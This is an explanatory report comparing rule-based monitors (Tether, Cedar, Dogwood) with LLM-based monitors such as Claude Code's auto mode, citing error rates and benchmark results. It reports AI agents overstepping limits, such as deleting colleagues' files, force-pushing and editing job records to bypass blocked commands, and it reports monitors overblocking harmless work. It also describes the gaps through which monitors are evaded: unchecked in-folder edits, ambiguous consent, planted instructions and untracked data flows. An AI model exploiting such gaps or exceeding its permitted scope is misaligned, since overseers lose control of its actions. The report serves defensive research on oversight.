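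The difficulty disappears in a more restricted language. Ray's version has these limits:

- Counters only go up.
- A rule compares a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number and never with another counter.
- A rule about one recipient reads and changes only that recipient's counters.
- Separate rules do not depend on one another's stored values.

With these limits, a program has only a finite number of cases to examine. Once a total has passed £500, its exact value no longer affects any test against £500, so the program can treat every larger total as £501. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because if some sequence of transfers takes somebody over the cap, the transfers to that person alone do so as well.

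Comparing counters with each other would bring the problem back, because the difference between two rising counters can fall as well as rise. Even in the restricted language, an analysis can take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set (the analysis is in PSPACE). The language can express spending caps, rate limits, revocation and "log in before access". Ray finds that it can express the common rules of Progent, an existing system.

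Basin and colleagues studied whether a monitor can enforce a given policy. A program can always determine this if a finite-state machine describes the policy, but no program can determine it for every policy that needs a context-free grammar, a notation that can describe nested brackets.

### Finding out what a command does

The transfer tool is easy to monitor because each call includes a recipient and an amount. A coding agent's commands contain much less information about what they will do. For example, `python report.py` might format a table, or it might read a password file and send it to an outside server. A monitor can't determine which from the command's text alone, and if it runs the command to find out, it may detect the harm too late to prevent it.

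Sistla and colleagues built Tether to run the command first and decide afterwards whether its effects become real. For each command the system does the following:

1. It gives the command a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read existing files, but anything it changes goes into the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A proxy holds outgoing web requests.
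3. An inference program translates this record into *abstract actions*. There are eleven of these, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
4. The policy engine checks the abstract actions in order and updates its stored security labels as it goes.
5. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the file changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Tether cannot hold a web request until the whole command finishes, because the program may need the reply to continue. When a request reaches the proxy, Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it.

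The translation tracks how data moves between files. If a process writes to a file without having read any other, Tether records a write. If it has read one other file first, Tether records a copy from that file. If it has read several, Tether records a combination of them. This works for any program that uses the traced system calls, whether the agent runs a standard copying tool or a script it wrote.

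### Labels that travel with the data

Tether gives each file a confidentiality label, which in the example policy is one of four levels: Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. A second label records whether the content is trusted. There is also a label for the agent's own context, the text that the model has read so far. With σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *C* for the label of the context, and max for the more restrictive of two labels, the main updates are:

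| Abstract action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| Read *f* into the agent's context | *C* becomes max(*C*, σ(*f*)) |
| Write from the context to *f* | σ(*f*) becomes max(σ(*f*), *C*) |
| Copy *f* to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) |
| Combine *f* and *g* into *h* | σ(*h*) becomes max(σ(*f*), σ(*g*)) |
| Upload *f* | No change |

(For copying and combining, Tether also takes account of a label on the destination folder, which the table leaves out.)

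Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may publish status reports on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but must not publish the company's server inventory. The inventory has the label Sensitive and everything else starts as Public. One rule allows the upload of a file only if its label is Public. The agent then issues three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
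|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based only on the command's text could allow one and deny the other. The copy does no harm because the data stays on the machine, so Tether allows it and records the new label.

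The same rule applies when the agent copies data through intermediate files. If it copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label follows the data at each step, and Tether still denies the upload. The agent can upload a copy of a public template, because that copy's label never rose.

Reading the inventory has wider consequences than copying it. If the agent prints the file to its screen, the contents enter its context and *C* rises to Sensitive. The model could then retype what it has read, so a fuller version of the rule checks *C* as well as the file's label. Once *C* is Sensitive, Tether denies every upload to GitHub, even of the public template. This policy never lowers *C*. Systems of this type often include a "declassify" action that lets an authorised person lower a label, and Sistla and colleagues note that they could add one.

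Tether cannot currently enforce the payment cap because it stores only labels and the agent's privilege level. Its developers list action counts and rate limits as future extensions.

### What the proofs establish

Besides the two results described earlier, the Tether team used Lean to prove two properties of the policy language. Adding a permissive rule never reverses a refusal by an existing rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The second property prevents a problem familiar from long lists of firewall rules, where moving one line can change what the others do.

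Other proofs concern a particular policy. Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy for their experiments that has 24 rules with many lists of exceptions, too many for a reader to be confident that no combination leaves a gap. They stated seven properties the policy should have and proved each of them. One is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot afterwards gain administrator rights.

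Each proof covers every possible starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. The proofs work by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that no action the policy allows can break it. The property about data leaving the network is defined by where data has actually moved in the sequence, not by the labels, so its proof also shows that the labels track the data's movement.

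A language model helped write these proofs, but this does not weaken them, because Lean checks every step and rejects a proof with a gap. If the policy is faulty, no proof exists, and the model can search for a sequence of actions that breaks the property. Ray's impossibility result does not rule out these proofs, because it applies to a procedure that must work for every rule set in a sufficiently rich language, and Sistla and colleagues needed proofs about only one policy, in a language without counters.

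The proofs take as given the labels people assign. The experimental policy treats any file that no labelling rule covers as Public, so if nobody had marked the inventory as Sensitive, Tether would have let the agent publish it without violating any theorem.

### The semantic contract

All these proofs are about abstract actions, so they apply to a real computer only if those actions correctly represent what the commands did. Sistla and colleagues call this correspondence the *semantic contract*, and every guarantee that Tether gives depends on it.

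Schneider described the same dependence in 2000 with a simpler rule, "no sending after reading a file". An automaton that enforces it needs only two states, one for before the first read and one for after. But the rule prevents leaks only if "send" covers every way the system can send data, and Schneider warned that some of these may be deep inside the system.

Missing a copy and assuming one that never happened both break the contract, but a missed copy can let a secret out, while a wrongly assumed one only sets a label too high and restricts the agent more than necessary. Tether is designed to err towards assuming too many copies. When a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if what the process wrote had nothing to do with what it read.

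This is the stricter rule that Schneider's analysis requires, since a monitor cannot determine the exact flow of information from one run. A noticeable drawback is that an agent searching the whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones, and Tether reacts as if the agent had read them all.

Tether also cannot always infer how data moves, and in those cases it has to block the operation or leave it unchecked. It blocks certain operating-system interfaces that move data without the usual read and write calls. The current version can inspect encrypted web traffic only for simulated sites. It does not track data through a database, although a policy can forbid connections to one. On test runs that stayed within its scope, Tether stopped every attack with few false alarms.

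Improving the inference would not help with harm that depends on meaning. If an agent is allowed to edit a program and deliberately inserts an error, the system calls are the same as for a good edit. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a trusted language model could supply the missing judgement as a further abstract action. The guarantee would then depend on that model being right, just as Ray's theorem depends on the answers in Π.

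### How much history a rule system keeps

Most deterministic checks in use are simpler than Tether, and the main difference is how much they store from one action to the next. An *allowlist* contains the permitted files, programs or websites. The monitor compares each action with the list and stores nothing between actions. OpenShell, a sandbox from Nvidia, works largely this way. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, allows richer conditions on who is doing what to which resource, but it also evaluates each request separately.

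A check with no memory of the agent's earlier actions is enough for many rules, such as one requiring that a recipient be on an approved list. Systems without memory are also easier to analyse. Cedar and OpenShell both come with tools that can prove facts about single actions, for example that one policy permits nothing that another forbids.

Sistla and colleagues wrote policies for the server inventory example in several of these systems:

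| System | What it stores between actions | First upload | Upload after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cedar | Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dogwood | A log of recent events | Allowed | Denied, if a rule matches the copy |
| Tether | A label for each file | Allowed | Denied |

Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on past events. Its rules can refer to a log that goes back 24 hours by default, so a rule can deny the upload of any file the agent recently copied from the inventory. However, that rule does not match if the data passed through a temporary file on the way. Catching two copies in a row requires a second rule, and catching three requires a third.

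The number of rules grows quickly if there are several ways to copy. With *m* of them, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. For three ways of copying and chains of up to four, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. An author could instead block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also stop it from publishing the harmless template. A label avoids the choice because it summarises a file's whole history in one stored value. The comparison comes from Tether's own developers, who chose the example and wrote the rival policies, but the differences follow from what each system stores.

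AgentSpec and Progent, two research systems that check an agent's tool calls against written rules, are harder to classify. Sistla and colleagues call both stateless. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that typical rules in such systems inspect the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. A rule might refuse payments above a certain amount or require the user's consent before a deletion. They add that some of the engines do keep state, and that a programmer could encode a longer history with enough effort. The limitation is therefore partly that longer histories are inconvenient to encode.

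A single flag is enough for the revocation rule. A flag meaning "the agent has touched the inventory" would stop the third command in Tether's example, but it would also stop the upload of the template, since one flag cannot distinguish between files.

Kekatos and colleagues argue for a general language in which rules can refer to earlier events, the data in them and the time between them. One of their rules requires somebody to approve a deletion before an agent carries it out. In one recorded run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained confirmation to delete the entry and then deleted it. The run complied with the rule, but would have violated it without the confirmation.

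They applied five rules of this kind to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. These false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so a rule that requires prior approval flags every payment, just as a rule without memory would. When the records showed the source of a payee's details, rules that used this information were better at separating attacks from ordinary work.

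An operator who wants rules that depend on past events therefore has to record those events first, including approvals, times and the origin of data. Outsiders must not be able to write to this record. A rule that payee details must come from a trusted source gives no protection if a line in an incoming email can pass for that source.

### Getting the rules right

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on LLM agents, but they find that its guarantees usually cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They think the greatest obstacle is specification, which means turning what people want into a precise rule. Language models can't yet do this reliably. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes tasks for planning software,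 so the figures may not apply to monitoring rules. But a mistranslated monitoring rule can also be well formed, and the monitor will then enforce the wrong rule.

Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. To write their own policy, they repeatedly had a language model propose a version, ran that version on recorded tasks to see what it wrongly blocked or allowed, and used Lean to check that the seven properties still held before the next revision.

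## How does an LLM-based monitor decide, and how often is it wrong?

When written rules cannot settle a question, such as whether a user wanted a particular file deleted, an LLM-based monitor has to judge it, and it may be wrong. Anthropic has described one such monitor in detail, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

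### How the classifier reaches a verdict

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at release) with a long set of standing instructions. They direct it to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to judge the contents of the script. It works through these questions in order:

1. Does the action match a block rule? The default list has more than twenty, against such things as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent did not create.
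2. Does an exception apply? One exception covers installing software packages that the project already lists.
3. Did the user authorise this action?

Under the instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic divided the work into two stages. In the first, the model produces a single token (the unit of text a language model writes, often a whole word) meaning either "block" or "allow". Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action goes ahead. If it is "block", the same model reviews the same material with an instruction to reason before answering, and the second answer stands. Because only the final instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of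 the computation from the first.

The second stage can release an action that the first one flagged, but it never receives an action that the first one allowed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and only raise the miss rate. Suppose the first stage has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the second stage releases a share *h* of the harmful actions it receives and a share *g* of the harmless ones. Then for the two stages together,

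miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

false-alarm rate = *f* × (1 − *g*).

The design is worthwhile if *g* is much larger than *h*, meaning that reasoning clears many harmless actions and few harmful ones.

### What the classifier reads

The surrounding program gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and withholds the agent's prose and the results of those calls.

Anthropic removes the prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by asserting that a file is certainly its own. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier doesn't see the file, but it has enough reason to block the agent's proposal because the passwords would go to an address that the user never mentioned. Removing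 this text is a sensible precaution because what a monitor reads can sway its verdict, as Ray found with most of the judges he tested.

Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on these. When the classifier also received the prose and tool results, it did worse on real cases of overeagerness, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's view of events more influence. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

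Ignoring the agent's prose also protected the classifier when models' written reasoning became less informative to monitors in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported this decline for GPT-6 Astra.

Because of this restriction, if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

A related problem arises when an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent. The classifier then reads the first agent's instructions in place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs a check when the first agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the instructions with what the user asked for, and another when the second agent reports back.

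By August 2026 Anthropic had added some facts about the environment to the classifier's inputs. They now show whether an upload is going to a public or private code repository. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, they also include the repository's current state.

### The published error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

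| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Putting these figures into the two equations shows that the second stage, where the model reasons, released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it, compared with 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks. The reasoning distinguishes harmless actions well from the other two kinds, but it also more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions.

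The first stage alone would be hard to work with. At its false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks in a session after about 235 calls on average, compared with 5,000 calls at a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures and also the least certain. The monitor missed nine of 52 overeager actions, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

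Later tests gave results in the same range. In a study mainly about human reviewers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an outside company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the code repository. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real work.

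### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a "force-push", a command that overwrites the shared history of a code repository. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

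The user's words strongly affect these verdicts. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much freedom various defences leave an agent, tested auto mode on a series of tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's own message. That is often the right decision, since users may do as they like with their own files. For some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, Anthropic has added rules that the classifier is supposed to apply even when the user asks for an exception.

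### An independent test

When auto mode came out, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Some requests named one target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the researchers decided in advance which objects the agent was allowed to touch.

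The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. A language model labelled 142 of them unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Some of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because the classifier does not check edits inside the user's project folder. In this test, the folder also contained the files that recorded running jobs and stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the record instead.

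| Actions | Harmful | Miss rate | Harmless | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| All 253 | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

Even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones. It also blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones, far more than the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on ordinary work. A monitor that blocks at random would block the same share of harmful and harmless actions, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate would add up to 100%. The classifier's two rates add up to 102%, so over all the tasks together, its verdicts contained almost no information about whether the agent was allowed to touch the target.

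Ji and colleagues caution that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because they designed their tasks to be hard, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often almost identically named. In ordinary work, most calls are obviously harmless, and the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's data were noticeable enough that someone objected to them.

The test is still close to auto mode's intended use. Anthropic gives two examples of actions that the classifier should block. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, and it deletes a whole group of them from the shared server. In the other, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 harmful actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs.

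When a request concerned a live production system or another high-stakes target, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier flagged more requests without getting much better at distinguishing permitted targets from forbidden ones.

### Rules that the monitor never received

A retest in November 2026 explains much of this result. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two competitors with similar monitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. None of the three monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

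The researchers then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132 of them, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit. Ji and colleagues had described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but this was not true for most of the harmful actions in the retest.

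The monitors are still partly at fault, because Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A classifier that followed those instructions strictly would have blocked the deletion of a colleague's files. But it would also have blocked the deletion of the user's own files, because nothing in the request distinguished the two.

Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to the user "alex" and to the "auth" component. They then had each monitor judge the recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

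| Monitor | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users will often leave something out, and nobody has yet tested how well the monitors work with a partial statement.

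The added sentence helped the agents even more than the monitors. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The agents were cooperative and doing ordinary work, so the result does not extend to an agent that means to do harm.

Some errors remained even when the monitor had been given the rule and had detected the breach. Codex's monitor rates an action's authorisation and its risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

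The verdicts also varied between attempts. Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A deterministic check with the same inputs would have given the same answers each time.

### When more information helps

A theorem that Ray adapts from classical statistics explains why no amount of tuning can replace a missing rule. Let *I* be the information that a monitor receives about one action, and let roc(*β*; *I*) be the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule based on *I* can achieve while missing at most a share *β* of harmful actions. By definition, no model or prompt, and no combination of models, can do better with the same information. If nothing in *I* distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, the limit is

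roc(*β*; *I*) = 1 − *β*,

which is the performance of the monitor that blocks at random. If *I*′ contains everything in *I* and something more, then

roc(*β*; *I*′) ≤ roc(*β*; *I*) for every *β*.

Extra information therefore never makes the best possible monitor worse, but it can easily make a real one worse because a given model with a given prompt may use the extra text badly. Anthropic found this when it let the classifier read everything.

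Yang and colleagues measured both effects. They rebuilt Qwen Code's checking procedure to run with any model, tried it with nine models, and varied what the models read.

| What the monitor read | Miss rate, limits not stated | Miss rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

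The fact that a file belongs to somebody else can decide a case if the monitor has been told whether ownership matters, but is of little use otherwise. The clearest example was cancelling jobs, where a command often contains only an ID number. When the models were told the limits, they missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations if they could not read tool results and 4% if they could.

This weakens the case for withholding tool results from the monitor, as Claude Code and Qwen Code do, but does not overturn it. The main reason to withhold them is to protect the monitor from planted instructions, and Yang and colleagues did not plant any in what their monitors read. Supplying selected facts, such as a file's owner, may provide most of the benefit with less risk.

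Sometimes the monitor doesn't know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command that was exactly what the user had asked for. In one, the user told the agent to deploy a project with a certain tool, which also overwrote a source code file. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. The user hadn't consented to these effects, and the text of the commands didn't show them. The researchers' own monitor blocked both commands. It first runs a command in a sandbox, much as Tether does, and then gives a language model a short report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, and the whole process cost about two cents per task.

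In other cases, no single action reveals the harm. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine models on leaks that are visible only when two runs of an agent are compared. When the models judged actions one at a time, in 30 trials each, eight blocked nothing and the ninth intervened in three trials. When they could read both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and the other in 17. All nine easily detected an obvious leak in a single run, so they missed the other leaks for lack of information rather than ability. Schneider's limit on monitors that observe only one run applies to language models as much as to software.

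### Does a larger model judge better?

If monitors fail partly because models misread what they are given, a more capable model might do better. Yang and colleagues tested this by sending the recorded cases, with the original requests, to a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and hardly changed for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

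Ray asked a wider range of models, 23 in total, to score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office tasks, for how likely each was to violate a safety or security policy. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant.

He summarised each model's scores with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which measures how well a judge ranks harmful items above harmless ones, without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

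AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀),

where *s*₁ is the score of the harmful item and *s*₀ that of the harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The 23 models had AUCs between 0.660 and 0.858, which did not rise steadily with model size. Ray compared the other models with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model with an AUC of 0.813, and none was significantly better. With only 132 items, the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.1 or more, so it does not show that the models were equally good.

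A monitor has to operate at a particular threshold, and even with an AUC above 0.8 it can raise many false alarms there. When Ray set Gemma's threshold low enough to miss only about 1% of the harmful instructions, Gemma flagged 78% of the harmless ones.

This test is limited in what it can show about model size because its items are instructions with no record of where they came from or what the agent had done before. For example, "Send the payment to this account" is harmless if the user wrote it but harmful if it came from a planted message, and a model of any size would struggle to tell which from the sentence alone.

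### Who gave permission?

Ray ran a second test to see whether judges use that information when they have it. He presented each of 123 tool calls twice, with the same instruction both times. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. Tool output has no authority to instruct the agent, so a judge that attends to the source should give the second version a higher risk score.

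| Size of judge (parameters) | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tied | Scored lower | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

*Concordance*, the paired equivalent of the AUC, is the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly, with ties counting as half. The smallest model ignored the source completely, while the largest almost always took it into account. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the prompt labelled each source explicitly, which real records may not do. Still, even the largest model is small by current standards, so distinguishing who gave an instruction doesn't seem to require a leading model. Anthropic's classifier avoids part of the problem because the instructions it reads normally come only from the user.

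Real permissions can also expire, pass from one person to another or cover only part of what the agent proposes. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence about permission changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee has the authority to issue it and forbidden after somebody withdraws that authority. Three security experts labelled the cases independently.

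Two of eight monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model of moderate size, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which OpenAI designed to apply written policies. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the forbidden operations, presumably because operations such as an unauthorised refund contain nothing offensive.

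These results are much better than those on the maintenance tasks, most likely because the monitors received the policy and all the evidence they needed to apply it. However, a perfect score here did not mean perfect accuracy on every kind of permission. On 1,215 requests written in formal access-control languages, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one case, an employee asked to view an expense claim she had submitted. The rules gave her access through a chain of roles, which the model failed to follow.

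Jing and colleagues also found that some blocks came from formatting failures rather than the monitor's judgement. When they asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set out its findings and evidence in a fixed format, it failed to produce a usable verdict in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, and the system blocked the action each time. In an earlier run of this kind, the monitor blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks were due to formatting failures, and it allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. When software forced the model to follow the format, the monitor still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

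## What happens when both kinds of monitor judge the same actions?

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same inputs. Claude Code's monitor did not, although engineers can make a language model do so too. The more important differences are in what each kind of monitor catches, and several studies from 2026 ran both kinds on the same agents' work.

### What "deterministic" means

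A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most systems pick one at random according to those probabilities. Setting a parameter called the *temperature* to zero makes the system always take the most probable token, but its answers to the same question can still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

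The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

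*DiFR* (2025) notes that this kind of repeatability lasts only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation disappeared with more precise arithmetic. An operator who runs the monitor on its own machines could therefore get repeatable verdicts, though more slowly.

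Those verdicts could still be wrong every time, and the same is true of rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for tool calls, points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces wrong decisions, even when the software applies the rules consistently.

The real advantages of a written rule are that people can read it, prove things about it and repair it. If a check blocks a payment, someone can find the line responsible. There are proofs about Tether's policy, but no similar proofs for a language model, even one that always gives the same output for the same input. Correcting a faulty rule also fixes every case the rule covers. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether against an agent instructed to get past it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions, because each success exposed a specific gap that the developers could close.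 Rewording a language model's instructions may correct one mistake but leave a very similar one.

### Tether and auto mode on the same trajectories

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode on two collections of recorded agent work. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system-administration tasks in 88 Linux environments. LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in ten environments that imitate production systems. In some recordings the agent did only its main task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task.

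The researchers replayed each trajectory step by step and recorded whether each monitor stopped it. Tether used the same rules for every task, but the researchers adjusted the labels and lists of permitted files and hosts to fit each task's description. Auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's rules and lists added as text.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful trajectories caught | False alarms |
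|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
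| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

These rates are per trajectory, so they are not comparable with the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on single tool calls. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 0.4% false-alarm rate per call would interrupt about one in ten harmless tasks of 25 calls.

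The totals combine two benchmarks with very different results. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was far better on both measures. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two harmful trajectories and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. An operator on LinuxArena could use Tether to catch two more harmful trajectories, or auto mode with the policy to interrupt 46 fewer harmless ones.

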